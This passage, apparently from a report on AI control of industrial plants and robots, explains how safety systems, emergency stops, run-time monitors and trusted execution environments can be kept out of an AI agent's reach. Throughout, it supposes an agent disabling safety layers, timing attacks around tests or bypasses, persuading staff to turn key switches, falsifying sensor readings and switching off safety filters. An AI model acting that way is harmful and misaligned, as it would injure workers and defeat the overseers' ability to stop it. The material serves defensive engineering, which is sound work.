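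Software fits this scheme less well because it doesn't wear out. A program with a bug fails the same way whenever the same conditions arise, so there is no λ to put in the formula. For software, IEC 61508 instead prescribes stricter development and testing methods at higher levels.

### Two layers and one agent

Engineers combine layers of protection by multiplying. Suppose the reactor in the plant overheats dangerously 0.1 times a year, or once a decade, which is close to the best rate HSE lets anyone claim for a control system. The first layer is an operator who hears an alarm and shuts off the heating. HSE's typical figure for an operator is one failure in 10. The second layer is an SIS that fails one time in 100, the best that SIL 1 covers. If the layers fail independently, the plant can expect

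0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 accidents a year,

or one in 10,000 years.

But suppose that the alarm and the SIS both take instructions from computers that the agent runs, and that in 5% of overheating incidents the agent has disabled both. It might have done so by mistake, for example with a faulty update. In the other 95% of incidents, the layers fail independently, and both fail one time in 1,000. The expected rate is now

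0.1 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001) ≈ 0.005 accidents a year,

or one in about 200 years. The accident rate is some fifty times higher, although neither layer has become less reliable in its own tests.

Replacing the safety instrumented system (SIS) with one ten times as reliable would reduce the accident rate by less than 2%, because nearly all the accidents come from the 5% of incidents with shared failures. To bring the accident rate down to twice its original level, the plant would have to cut shared failures to about 0.1% of incidents, which it could do by removing the agent's access to one of the layers.

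Safety engineers can use a method in IEC 61508-6 (IEC, 2010) to estimate how much hardware failures with a common cause add to the probability of failure. Such a method works when these failures occur at a fairly stable rate, as they do with corrosion, lightning and bad batches of parts.

An agent that runs the heating can cause overheating whenever it chooses, so overheating has no fixed frequency like the 0.1 times a year used in the calculation. The 5% also no longer depends only on the equipment, because an agent that means to overheat the reactor can disable the layers first.

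Let *q* be the chance that the agent deliberately pushes the reactor past its limits in a given year. If it can disable both layers, the yearly chance of an accident from this cause is about *q*, whatever the PFDs are. If it can disable the alarm but can't access the SIS, the chance falls to about 0.01*q*. The separate SIS still reduces the risk by a factor of about 100, but tests of valves and relays provide no estimate of *q*.

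Even without access to the SIS, an agent that knows the test schedule could gain some advantage by acting just before a test. The PFD of 0.01 is an average, and the probability of a hidden fault is about twice as high at that point. The agent could also try repeatedly, although each time the system worked, the trip would alert the staff. It would have a better chance when technicians switch off a trip for maintenance, since that trip's probability of failure is then 1.

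### Therac-25

The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, is the best-known case of software replacing interlocks. Leveson and Turner's *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* compares its safety design with that of the earlier Therac-20. The Therac-20 also had a computer, but only for convenience, and the machine could run without it. Independent circuits monitored the electron beam, and mechanical interlocks prevented unsafe operation. For the Therac-25, the Canadian manufacturer, AECL, gave much of this work to software and decided not to duplicate all the hardware protections.

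Hospitals in the United States and Canada installed eleven of the machines. Between June 1985 and January 1987, six patients received massive overdoses, which caused deaths and serious injuries. Operators with only ordinary access entered treatments at a console, and software faults let the machine deliver the wrong dose. No attacker was involved. Without the hardware interlocks, patients had no protection independent of the software.

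AECL's March 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors, on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them, and considered only hardware faults in the computer. It gave a probability of 10⁻¹¹ that the computer would select the wrong energy and 4 × 10⁻⁹ that it would select the wrong mode, without justifying either figure. The company seems to have trusted its own conclusion. In February 1986 it told a clinic in Yakima, Washington, that an overdose was impossible, and in March it told a hospital in Tyler, Texas, the same thing. A second patient was overdosed at the Tyler hospital three weeks later.

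The Therac-20 is an unusually good comparison for the Therac-25 because the two machines shared some software. After the Therac-25 accidents, investigators found related faults in the Therac-20, but these had injured nobody because hardware interlocks stopped the machine from acting on them. On the Therac-25, which lacked those interlocks, the same kind of error injured patients. The machines differed in other ways too, so the comparison isn't a controlled experiment.

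AECL recalled the Therac-25 in 1987 and made extensive changes, including hardware safeguards against software errors. A plant that gives an AI agent control of dangerous equipment may be tempted to repeat AECL's mistake of relying on software instead of hardware interlocks. The agent may monitor the process better than the old relays did, which would make the relays look like a needless expense.

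### Triton

In 2017 attackers targeted the Triconex controllers that a petrochemical refinery in Saudi Arabia used to shut down its processes in an emergency. Their malware, which researchers call Triton, was the first publicly known to target a safety instrumented system (SIS). The US government attributes it to a Russian state research institute. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, the indictment of one of the institute's programmers alleges that the attackers meant to make the safety system run unsafely while appearing normal.

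Two weaknesses at the refinery mattered most. Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues (2022) found in *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study*, a report from the US research organisation MITRE, that the refinery had not properly separated its safety network from the rest of the plant. The second weakness involved the physical key switch on a Triconex controller, which blocks changes to the controller's program when set to "run". Dragos reports that the refinery had left the switch in "program" mode while the plant was operating.

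The attackers gained administrative access to equipment that was supposed to protect the plant from every other computer. The refinery could no longer be sure that its emergency shutdown would work. The attack came to light because the controllers failed a check of their own code and put the plant into a safe state. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) attributes the failed check to bugs in the malware.

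The refinery was therefore both well designed and lucky. The controllers' fail-safe response worked, stopping the process instead of letting it run in an uncertain state. But Jeffries and colleagues assume that the attackers didn't intend to fail and are probably working on doing better. The case shows that an SIS can survive a clumsy intrusion, but it doesn't establish what would have happened in a competent one.

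The people who supported the safety system first treated the shutdowns as technical faults, and the refinery called in cybersecurity specialists only after further failures. Staff might take even longer to understand what had happened in a plant where an AI agent sorts the fault reports.

In 2017, Dragos thought that attackers would find it much easier to shut a plant down than to damage it. To cause damage, they would need to know which limits mattered in that particular process, and Dragos doubted that they could learn this by spying on a network alone. An AI agent that has run a plant for a year already knows the process, so the plant has more reason to keep its safety system out of the agent's reach.

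Most of the remedies are cheap. The FBI recommends separate networks for safety systems, locked cabinets, a record of who holds the keys, and an alarm on operators' screens whenever a controller is in program mode. If an AI agent runs those screens, a lamp wired directly to the key switch would be a safer alarm. Schneider Electric has released controllers with stronger protections, although older ones remain in use. Jeffries and colleagues add protections that no program can alter, such as relief valves and dikes around tanks.

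While the safety controller's key switch is in the run position, an AI that has taken over every computer in the plant still can't rewrite the safety logic. Engineers have to turn the key to make legitimate changes, so the AI's remaining option is to persuade someone to turn it, for example by sending a plausible request for an update.

### How much separation

Plants differ greatly in how far they separate safety systems from control systems. *The impact of safety instrumented system isolation*, by Jamal and Daniels, who work in the Saudi oil and petrochemical industry, describes four arrangements. The last column of the table applies them to an agent that administers the control system.

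| Arrangement | What passes between control and safety | What the agent could do to the safety system |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated | Nothing, except files that staff carry by hand | Act only through people or the files they carry |
| Interfaced | Readings and alarms one way; requests for resets and bypasses the other | Ask for a reset or a bypass |
| Integrated, with restrictions | Most data, through firewalls or similar controls | Reach the controller if it also controls the firewall or finds a flaw in it |
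| Integrated and open | Everything | Reach the controller directly |

In an interfaced system, an agent with only ordinary access can still turn off a trip if the safety instrumented system grants every bypass request automatically. A person at the safety controller should have to approve each request.

A one-way gateway, often called a data diode, avoids this problem because its hardware passes data in only one direction. The control system receives readings from the SIS but can't send anything back. Operators can then compare the two systems' temperature readings, which HSE recommends for finding faulty sensors, and the agent can see the SIS readings but can't alter them.

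Isolation has drawbacks. Jamal and Daniels point out that operators have to watch a second set of screens, engineers have to carry updates on USB drives, which are hard to protect, and staff may neglect the security of a system they think nobody can reach. Integrated systems are cheaper and show the whole sequence of events after an incident. For these reasons, the industry had been moving towards integration for about a decade before Triton.

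Nuclear regulators leave less of this to the owner. The US design criteria for nuclear power plants include Criterion 24, "Separation of Protection and Control Systems", which covers the control system and the protection system that shuts the reactor down. If a single component of the control system, or a single component shared by both systems, fails, the remaining protection system must still meet all its requirements for reliability, redundancy and independence. Designers must also limit the connections between the two systems. Under Criterion 23, the protection system must go to a safe state if it loses power or its parts become disconnected. CustomsMobile, a site that republishes federal rules, still listed Criterion 24 in August 2026.

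Criterion 24 would keep many of an AI's mistakes in the control room from disabling the reactor's shutdown system. But its test covers only the failure of a single component, and an AI that runs the control system can misuse all of that system's components at once, including any shared with the shutdown system. To guard against that, a designer would have to limit connections between the two systems more strictly than the single-failure test requires.

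Regulators relax the rule where an accident would do less harm. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, starts from the principle that most research reactors and similar facilities can be acceptably safe without this separation. Power plants must follow different editions of the engineering standard, depending partly on when the NRC licensed them. In September 2026 the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) gave 30 October as the expected date of a rule adopting the 2018 edition. The rules may change more widely, because the president ordered the agency in May 2025 to revise all its regulations within 18 months, according to the NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*.

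### The 2025 guidance on AI in plants

In December 2025, nine security agencies from seven countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, their term for computers that monitor or control physical equipment. The US agency CISA led the work with its Australian counterpart. The guidance is voluntary for owners of critical infrastructure.

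The agencies' guidance says that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", because AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and models can invent plausible but false information. It describes language models as typically working on business networks, sometimes with data exported from the plant, while simpler predictive models work closer to the machines. The hypothetical agent, which opens valves and once held the safety password, goes well beyond these uses.

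The agencies want owners to limit AI's active control of equipment when no person is involved. They warn that a problem can escalate before operators notice it. If an AI does change the control logic, they recommend using thresholds or independent sensor readings to decide when to bring a person in. They also want operators to keep practising manual control, because people who rely on an AI may lose the skills they need when it fails.

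HSE puts an operator's typical failure rate at one in 10, which improves to about one in 100 only with exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training. Those figures assume that the operator gets an accurate alarm. An operator isn't an independent layer of protection if they see the reactor only through screens that the agent controls, or if they approve changes based on the agent's own explanation.

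CISA says every process that uses AI should be able to fall back on conventional automation or manual control. Owners should set thresholds for switching back when the AI's performance drops, and plan how to bypass or replace it. The fallback has to work without the AI, so the plant must keep the old controllers working and exclude them from the machines the agent updates.

The agencies prefer that the plant push data out to the AI and that the AI have no standing connection back in. An AI that predicts when a generator needs repair can work this way because it only has to give advice. Attackers who take it over don't gain a path to the machinery. An agent that operates valves can't work behind a one-way connection, but the plant can still use one for the safety system, so that the safety system sends data out and accepts nothing.

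The advice mostly covers AI that makes mistakes or that attackers manipulate. Several of the measures would also restrain an AI that tried to get around its limits, as long as those measures run on equipment the AI doesn't administer.

### False trips, bypasses and unforeseen hazards

An SIS that stops a plant too readily is expensive. Instrumentation Tools' *Safety Instrumented Systems Proof Testing* distinguishes safe faults, which can stop the process for no reason, from dangerous faults, which may prevent the SIS from stopping it when necessary. Designs that reduce one kind of fault often increase the other.

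Suppose a temperature sensor misses a real hazard one time in 100 and gives a false alarm once in 10 years. If either of two such sensors can trip the plant, both miss a hazard only one time in 10,000, but false trips happen twice as often. If both must agree, false trips almost disappear, but the chance of missing a hazard rises to about 2 in 100. Many plants install three sensors and trip when any two agree. They then miss a hazard about 3 times in 10,000, and one faulty sensor can't stop the plant by itself. As before, these figures assume independent faults.

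False trips and maintenance both give people a reason to switch protection off. Technicians often can't test a sensor without bypassing the trip it controls. Bypassing a trip with a 0.01 probability of failure on demand for eight hours a month disables it for about 1.1% of the year, which more than doubles its average probability of failure. HSE asks owners to authorise, record and review every override, and some plants require two people to approve one.

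An AI agent makes bypasses riskier because it may plan both the maintenance and the production. It could schedule a difficult batch while the temperature trip is out of service, because its instructions don't connect the two. A plant can prevent this with a hardwired interlock that keeps the heating off during a bypass, or with a bypass switch that times out and that only a person at the cabinet can turn.

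A separate safety controller doesn't protect against a hazard that the engineers never considered. HSE's *Out of control* (2003) reprints a 1995 analysis of 34 incidents involving control systems, and HSE considers its lessons still valid. Inadequate specification was the main cause of 44% of the incidents, as FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* reports. In those cases, the equipment may have done exactly what its designers specified. Another 20% of the incidents came from changes made after the system had entered service.

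An AI agent that keeps changing a process to improve it can make the safety trip's setting too high. The engineers set the trip at 180 °C for the plant's original recipe. If the agent finds a more productive mixture that becomes unstable at 160 °C, the trip will still pass every test but activate only at 180 °C. HSE warns about a similar case, in which a control system measures out the ingredients and the wrong quantities could start an unintended reaction, and calls for a separate safeguard. For the agent, that means a fixed list of recipes that it can't edit, and a new hazard analysis by people before they add a recipe.

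## Emergency stops and motion limits on robots

An emergency stop on a factory robot is a trip that a person operates by hand. Like the stirrer relay in the plant, it relies on a small circuit, separate from the computer that runs the machine, which keeps the power on only while nothing is wrong. Robots are harder to stop safely because their dangerous parts move close to people and some robots need power to stay upright.

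### From the button to the motor

The emergency stop button holds two pairs of electrical contacts, each completing its own loop of wire. A small current flows through both loops while the robot is allowed to move, and pressing the button breaks both loops. Eaton, which makes electrical equipment, calls this the closed-circuit principle. Cutting a cable has the same effect as pressing the button.

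Both loops end at a safety relay. An ordinary relay's contacts can fuse together as they wear out, and Eaton warns that the machine would then keep running after someone pressed the button. AutomationDirect's *Safety Relays Buying Guide* explains that some safety relays compare two input channels, so that a single failure doesn't disable the stop.

The relay then acts on the motor drives, the electronic units that feed the motors. It can open heavy switches in their power supply or trigger safe torque off. A drive turns a motor by switching transistors on and off in a timed pattern. Safe torque off blocks the signals to those transistors, so the motor can't produce turning force, whatever commands the drive receives. It doesn't slow the motor down, and a raised arm would sag, so robot arms usually have brakes that springs apply and electricity releases.

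The robot's main computer is not part of this chain. It receives a signal that a stop has happened so that it can show a message, but the stop doesn't depend on it. That computer runs too much software to test completely, and on an AI-driven robot it may also run the model. An ABB robot manual, reposted as ManualsLib's *What is an emergency stop?*, defines an emergency stop as a state that overrides any other robot control and disconnects the motors' power. An AI with administrative access to the main computer can't prevent such a stop. Palisade's robot dog lacked this protection because its button worked through software that could be edited.

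A buyer can't tell from the button which kind of stop a robot has. Boston Dynamics' *E-Stop Service* describes the stop service on its four-legged robot Spot as "software-implemented". One or more outside computers must keep confirming that they can communicate with the robot, and if a confirmation fails to arrive, the robot turns off its motors. Up to software version 3.2, Spot wouldn't power its motors unless someone had set up this service, but since version 3.3, operators can run the robot without it. On a wheeled robot described in Husarion's *EMU Configuration*, software commands can change the stop state only while a small physical switch is on. Like the key switch on a Triconex controller, this switch protects the robot only if people leave it in the right position.

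### Three categories of stop

Engineers sort stops by what happens to the power. An emergency stop must belong to category 0 or 1.

| Category | What happens | What has to work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The power goes off at once | The relay and the brakes |
| 1 | The motors slow the robot down, then the power goes off | The motor control during braking, then the relay |
| 2 | The motors slow the robot down and hold it still with the power on | The motor control and a monitor, for as long as the stop lasts |

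A category 0 stop, which is uncontrolled, depends least on software. The wheeled robots in MiR's *Safety functions overview* use it for their emergency stop, together with spring-applied brakes. An uncontrolled stop puts more strain on the machinery, so the ABB manual recommends a controlled stop, although the uncontrolled one is the default.

A category 1 stop depends briefly on the motor control. Some safety relays limit that period with timed contacts. Automation Primer's *Emergency Stops and Guard Circuits* describes these contacts as allowing an axis to come to a controlled halt before it loses its holding force. If the timer allows half a second and an AI controls the motors, the AI could ignore the stop command for at most half a second. At 1.5 m/s the robot would travel 0.75 m in that time, so whoever sets the delay should count that distance as unprotected.

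A Category 2 stop lets a robot resume quickly after someone has walked through its area. OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a manual for US workplace inspectors, explains that the power stays on and that any movement by the robot while it should be still triggers an immediate stop. The monitor that detects this movement has to be separate from the software that might cause it.

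### Limits on speed and force

Emergency stops act after something has gone wrong. Robots that share space with people also need limits on how they move in normal operation. OSHA describes two main methods of setting these limits.

In speed and separation monitoring, sensors detect an approaching person, and the robot slows as the person gets closer and stops before contact. In power and force limiting, the robot may touch people, but too gently to injure them. When a technician stands inside a robot's fenced area to program it, the robot may move at no more than 250 mm/s, and only while the technician holds a switch in its middle position. Letting go of the switch or squeezing it hard stops the robot. Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so the same robot carries 36 times as much energy at 1.5 m/s as at 250 mm/s.

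A manufacturer can limit force by fitting motors too weak to hurt anyone, or by fitting strong motors with sensors in the joints and a safety controller that stops the robot when a reading is too high. An AI can't change the first kind of limit without rebuilding the robot, but the second kind is a setting. OSHA notes that such functions aren't visible from outside and recommends that trained staff check their configuration. If the AI administers the computer that stores the configuration, checking it once at installation isn't enough, because the AI could change it later. The plant would do better to keep the settings on a safety controller where the AI has no account.

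Force limits also offer little protection from what the robot is holding. A low-force arm can still carry a knife or a pan of hot oil, and OSHA notes that even low-energy robots can do very dangerous work.

### Robots that fall when the power goes off

A factory arm is bolted to the floor, so cutting its power leaves it safe. A walking robot balances by adjusting its joints many times a second, so it falls when the power is cut. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* warns that the fall may be more dangerous than the hazard that prompted the stop.

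Manufacturers of legged robots handle emergency stops in different ways, none as good as a brake on a wheel. Spot's operators can cut the power immediately or have the robot try to halt and sit before the power goes off. Boston Dynamics' *Robot Services* encourages the second option, because an abrupt cut makes the robot drop. Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency stop procedures* describes a four-legged robot whose stop button makes the joints resist movement, so that it sinks rather than drops. Users should assume that it needs up to about a metre to stop on flat ground. AgiBot's *Shutdown Guide* describes a humanoid that stops when a person uses a handheld controller to remove all force from its joints. According to the guide, people should support the robot during a normal shutdown so that it doesn't fall.

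Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes how the company changed the emergency stop on Digit, its warehouse humanoid. The third generation had only a remote emergency stop. Agility then added a safety controller outside the robot, but the robot fell when communication failed. Later it put a separate safety computer on board and gave Digit a category 1 stop, which also operates if the connection drops. According to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*, the safety computer's functions meet performance level d, which requires fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours. Agility has still kept every deployed Digit behind barriers, but it wants its next model to work near people without them.

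A controlled stop on a humanoid needs working software, and researchers are now training neural networks to perform it. Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, trained one for the Unitree G1, a small humanoid. They started a simulated G1 from 179,650 poses and speeds taken from recordings of human movement, and the network brought it to a stable stand in 96.4% of cases. That is about one failure in 28 attempts. A plant trip that failed that often would meet only the lowest integrity level. The robot could recover from most slow movements, but the success rate began to drop between 2 and 3 m/s.

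The trusted computing base of a fixed arm's emergency stop is a relay, some wiring and a brake. On a humanoid, it also includes the balance software, the joint sensors and the computer that runs them. If an AI with administrative access can alter that computer, people can no longer count on the robot to stay upright when it stops. They can still rely on a hard-wired power cut, as long as everyone stays far enough away that the robot won't hit them when it falls.

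### Standards and the EU Machinery Regulation

The main international standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which ISO thoroughly revised in February 2025. IDEC, a maker of safety switches, says the new clauses include ones on cybersecurity, safety functions, a normal stop, and local and remote control with a single point of control. A single point of control means that nobody can start the robot from elsewhere while a technician is moving it from a handheld panel. This restriction should also apply to an AI that sends the robot commands over a network. One annex sets binding performance requirements for safety functions. The standard also sorts robots into classes to help users decide how much protection they need.

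The standard doesn't cover many of the robots that AI companies now have in mind. ANSI's published scope for its first part excludes robots the public can reach, such as service robots and consumer products, and robots made before the standard came out.

Walking robots will get their own standard, ISO 25785-1. ISO defines "actively controlled stability" as needing active control to stay balanced, so the robot could become unstable without power. The definition covers two-legged, four-legged and balancing wheeled robots. In mid-2026 the standard was still a committee draft under consultation. Novanta's *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* gives a July 2025 start and a three-year timeline for development, which points to completion in about mid-2028. The draft covers only workplaces that keep the public out, so a humanoid in a kitchen would fall outside it. A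 planned second part will cover how companies integrate the robots into their sites.

EU law goes further on AI. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, replaces a directive from 2006 and applies from 20 January 2027. Several of its requirements bear directly on an AI that might interfere with its own safeguards:

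- The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules, even while the machine is learning, if the change could create a hazard.
- Once someone has given a stop command, nothing may prevent the machine from stopping.
- The emergency stop must work at all times and in every operating mode. It is a backup for other protection and can't replace it.
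- The machine must collect evidence of any change to its installed software or configuration, whether or not the change was legitimate.
- A machine with "self-evolving behaviour" may not act beyond its defined task and movement space.

The first requirement would rule out a robot whose AI can raise its own speed limit to a dangerous level. The regulation also requires control systems to withstand foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties. A robot's own AI is not really a third party, so the rule against changes generated by the machine itself is more useful here.

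If machine learning with self-evolving behaviour provides the safety function, the manufacturer has to follow a stricter procedure that involves an outside assessor. An AI that only chooses the robot's tasks doesn't trigger this procedure, as long as conventional equipment provides the protection. The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", and lawyers could argue over whether the term includes a network that stops learning before the manufacturer sells it, such as Long and colleagues' stop network.

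Some of the requirements are hard to apply to walking robots. An emergency stop must act as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks", and a power failure must not cause a hazardous situation. A humanoid that falls on someone when its battery fails would seem to breach the second rule. However, if current technology makes a requirement's objective impossible to meet, the manufacturer only has to come as close to it as possible.

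The regulation affects what manufacturers build and sell, but it doesn't itself block any action. It also exempts machines designed for temporary use in research laboratories, where some of the least predictable robots are likely to be.

### Run-time assurance

No one can verify a large neural network in the way Anderson wanted. Run-time assurance instead verifies a smaller system, made up of a monitor and a simple backup controller. The network drives the robot as long as the backup could still bring it to a safe state. Before each command, the monitor checks whether the backup could still do so after the command is carried out. If not, the backup takes over. For a wheeled robot, the backup may simply brake.

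The robot starts in a state from which the backup can keep it safe, and the monitor allows only commands that lead to another such state. So the robot always stays in such states, whatever commands the network sends. Engineers have to verify the monitor, the backup and the switch between them, but not the network.

Suppose a wheeled robot travels at speed *v*, takes a time *t* to react and then brakes with a deceleration *a*. Its stopping distance is

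*d* = *vt* + *v*² / 2*a*.

A robot moving at 1.5 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.1 s and braking at 3 m/s², travels 0.15 m before the brakes act and 0.375 m while they do, or 0.525 m in all. The monitor must trigger the stop while the nearest obstacle is still at least that far away. If a person is walking towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, the monitor must also allow for the 0.96 m they cover in the 0.6 s the robot takes to stop.

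Now suppose something has falsified the speed reading, and the monitor receives 1.0 m/s instead of 1.5. It calculates a stopping distance of 0.267 m, about half the true figure. If it triggers the stop only when a stationary person is that close, the robot hits them at about 1.2 m/s, even though the monitor's program has worked exactly as its designers proved it would.

Weak brakes have a similar effect. If they slow the robot at 2 m/s² instead of 3, it needs 0.713 m to stop, and a monitor set for 3 m/s² will act too late. The guarantee therefore depends on keeping the sensors and brakes independent of the AI, which can defeat it without touching the monitor if it has administrative access to the speed sensor's settings or physical access to the brakes. The usual remedy for a compromised speed sensor is to add a second one with its own wiring and stop the robot whenever the two disagree.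 Regular braking tests, using a measuring device that the AI doesn't run, would catch weak brakes.

### Filters under AI-driven robots

Researchers have recently put safety filters of this kind under robots that AI models control. Many of these filters correct the model's command instead of replacing it. They calculate a quantity *h*, which is positive while the robot is clear of a hazard, and change the command as little as possible so that

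d*h*/d*t* + α*h* ≥ 0.

This caps the robot's speed toward a hazard in proportion to the remaining distance. With α = 10 per second, a part of the arm that is 10 cm from a glass may approach it at up to 1 m/s, and at 1 cm the limit falls to 0.1 m/s.

In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, Agarwal (2026) tested a filter with that setting under π0.5, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into arm movements. The filter protected the gripper, wrist and forearm, and followed the hazard as it moved. In simulation, it reduced collisions from 65.62% of episodes to 27.27% and raised the share of episodes in which the robot finished its task without a collision from 29.35% to 50.43%. A real arm came into contact with the hazard in 3 of 16 episodes with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. If the filter made no difference, a gap that large would appear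 by chance only about 1% of the time.

With Agarwal's filter, the arm still hit something in more than a quarter of simulated episodes, so the filter is no substitute for a fence. The mathematical guarantee assumes that the hazard stays still and that its shape and the arm's position are known exactly. But Agarwal's system estimates the hazard from camera images and updates its position only every fifth control step, so Agarwal presents the lower collision rate as an experimental result rather than a proven one. An AI model also chooses which object to avoid, and the filter doesn't keep the arm away from objects the model doesn't name.

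Two details of the design would matter more if the model were trying to get around the filter. First, when the filter can't find a safe command, it records the model's original command and passes it through, whereas a plant trip goes to a safe state when it can't reach a result. Second, the filter runs on the same laptop processor as the model. This keeps it fast, at 2.2 milliseconds or less in 99% of cases, but a model with administrative access to the laptop could switch it off. Stopping the arm when the filter finds no safe command would fix the first fault, and moving the filter to a separate safety controller would fix the second.

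Cameras are a common weak point. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) tested filters that take their safety rules as written instructions. The filters reduced collisions, but collision rates in two tasks still ranged from 46% to 72% when the filters worked from images instead of exact obstacle positions.

Filters can also make the AI less reliable. As *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) explains, a correction can push the robot into positions that rarely appeared in the model's training. Braking along the planned path avoids this but can't take the robot around an obstacle. The paper proposes training the model on more varied ways of doing each task, so that it can carry on after a correction.

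For humanoids, the monitor must predict whether the robot can stop without falling. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, trained a network to do this for a G1 that carried objects from a conveyor. In five new runs on the real robot, the network identified 94.1% of the states in which a stop would fail and 70.0% of the states in which a stop would succeed. In simulation, the most cautious setting flagged 99.38% of the unsafe states but also 38% of the safe ones. That many false alarms would tempt the robot's owners to turn the monitor off.

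SIL 2 covers the stop itself as well as the monitor, and a monitor in continuous use is judged by its dangerous failures per hour. Catching more than 99% of bad states therefore doesn't necessarily satisfy SIL 2, though Sun and colleagues argue that it does. Their figure also comes from simulation. When they made the simulated floor grippier than usual, a monitor that normally caught 88.8% of bad states caught only 74.7%.

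Long and colleagues' system uses two networks and allows a stop only if both have approved the robot's state in each of the last five readings. Otherwise it lets the robot go down with its joints resisting. In simulated episodes like those in training, it wrongly approved 31 of 797 stops that ended in failure. In a separate test on the real robot, the researchers triggered the stop near the riskiest moment of five motions, 30 times each. The stop failed one to three times for each of the three easiest motions, about half the time for the second-hardest, and 28 times for the hardest. The researchers hadn't recorded the robot's pose, so they inferred these failures from the networks' own readings.

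In these humanoid systems, both the monitor and the backup are trained networks. They may well be the best available way to stop a humanoid, but neither is the simple, verified component that the argument for run-time assurance depends on.

### When the robot can reach its own controls

Engineers can mark out everything that a robot arm bolted to the floor could ever touch and put the control cabinet outside that area. A mobile robot with hands has no such fixed boundary, because it may move within reach of a safeguard that it couldn't alter before.

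A robot can press its own emergency stop button without doing harm, but it might do harm by releasing the button after a person has pressed it. Under the EU regulation, releasing the button must only permit a restart, which then takes a separate, deliberate action. In Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop and Recovery Procedures*, a person turns the button back and then uses the control screen. Rainbow's robot has four legs, but an AI could do both steps if it controlled a robot with hands and also ran the control screen. If the reset required a key and had to be done somewhere the robot can't enter, a person would still decide whether to restart it.

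Physical access to the control cabinet is more serious because it removes a relay's advantage over software. The closed-circuit principle ensures that accidental damage stops the robot, but a deliberate alteration might not. A lock helps, as does a door switch that cuts power to the motors whenever the cabinet opens. Both the cabinet and the switch must withstand the robot's tools.

People can't stop a battery-powered robot by unplugging it, so the cut-off has to sit inside the body, between the battery and the motors. A robot that changes its own batteries needs access to the battery compartment, so the manufacturer should place the cut-off where power from every battery must pass through it to reach the motors. Keeping control of the charging station gives people a slower way to stop the robot, which can't work for long without recharging.

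People need to reach the controls too. A button on the robot's back requires someone to approach a machine that may be out of control. A handheld transmitter is safer, especially if the robot stops whenever it loses the signal, because it then can't keep moving by leaving the transmitter's range. But if an AI administers the computer that sends the signal, the AI controls whether the robot is allowed to move. Barez calls for a physical emergency brake and for zones around people that a robot's arms can't enter. Existing relays make the brake possible, at least on robots that don't fall over when stopped, but the zones depend on sensors that can find people reliably.

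If one AI operates several robots, engineers have to check what each robot can reach on the others. A robot may be unable to reach a panel on its own back, but another robot standing behind it could reach the panel easily.

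## Trusted execution environments

A relay can enforce a limit on torque or temperature, but enforcing a rule about which web addresses or recipes are allowed takes a program. Whoever administers the computer can normally change that program. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area that the processor protects so that even the computer's administrator can't read or change what is inside.

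Intel's SGX protects selected parts of a program. Intel's TDX, AMD's SEV-SNP and Arm's CCA protect a whole virtual machine, so ordinary software can run inside with few changes. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a review of TEEs for AI agents, cites a 2025 survey of more than 600 IT leaders. In that survey, 18% of organisations already used such technology in production and another 57% were testing it.

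### How the processor keeps its administrator out

A server runs virtual machines under a hypervisor, a program that divides processor time, memory and devices among them. Normally the hypervisor and its administrator can read and change everything in the virtual machines. AMD designed SEV-SNP to protect virtual machines from a hostile hypervisor while still letting it run the server, as Asad, McClurg and Woodhead explain in *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026). Suppose the hypothetical plant runs a filter on valve commands in a protected virtual machine, on a server that the agent administers.

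**Memory encryption.** AMD's chips contain a small secure processor with its own firmware. It creates a random key for each protected machine and gives it to the memory controller, the part of the chip that exchanges data with memory. The controller encrypts data when the protected machine writes it to memory and decrypts it when the machine reads it back. The hypervisor never receives the key, so an agent that copies the filter's memory gets only encrypted data. When the protected machine pauses, the chip also encrypts the values the machine was working on.

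**Access checks.** An agent that can't read a piece of memory might still replace it, for example with an old copy from before the plant tightened the valve limits. To prevent this, the chip keeps a table that records, for every 4-kilobyte page of memory, which machine owns the page and the address that machine uses for it. The protected machine must accept each page before using it, and if the hypervisor reassigns a page, the chip cancels the acceptance. So when the protected machine reads its private memory, it gets either what it last wrote or an error. AMD's earlier designs, SEV and SEV-ES, lacked this table, so they hid a program's data without reliably protecting it from changes.

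**Measured launch.** Neither protection helps if the agent loads a different filter at the start. As the secure processor loads the protected machine, it therefore computes a fingerprint of the contents using a hash function *H*, which turns any data into a short number that changes if the data changes. Each page updates the fingerprint *d*:

*d*ᵢ = *H*(*d*ᵢ₋₁, *H*(pageᵢ), addressᵢ, typeᵢ, permissionsᵢ).

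The fingerprint depends on every measured byte, its position and the loading order. It typically covers the firmware, the operating-system kernel and the start-up files, but nothing the machine loads later. If the filter reads its temperature limit from a disk after starting, the fingerprint is the same whether the limit is 180 °C or 400 °C, so the measured code has to check the disk's contents itself.

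**Attestation.** The protected machine can then request a signed report from the secure processor. The report contains the fingerprint, the firmware versions, settings such as whether debugging is allowed, and 64 bytes that the protected machine supplies. The secure processor signs it with a key derived from secrets that AMD put in the chip during manufacture. A verifier elsewhere, such as the plant owner's computer, checks the signature against AMD's certificates and compares the fingerprint with the expected one.

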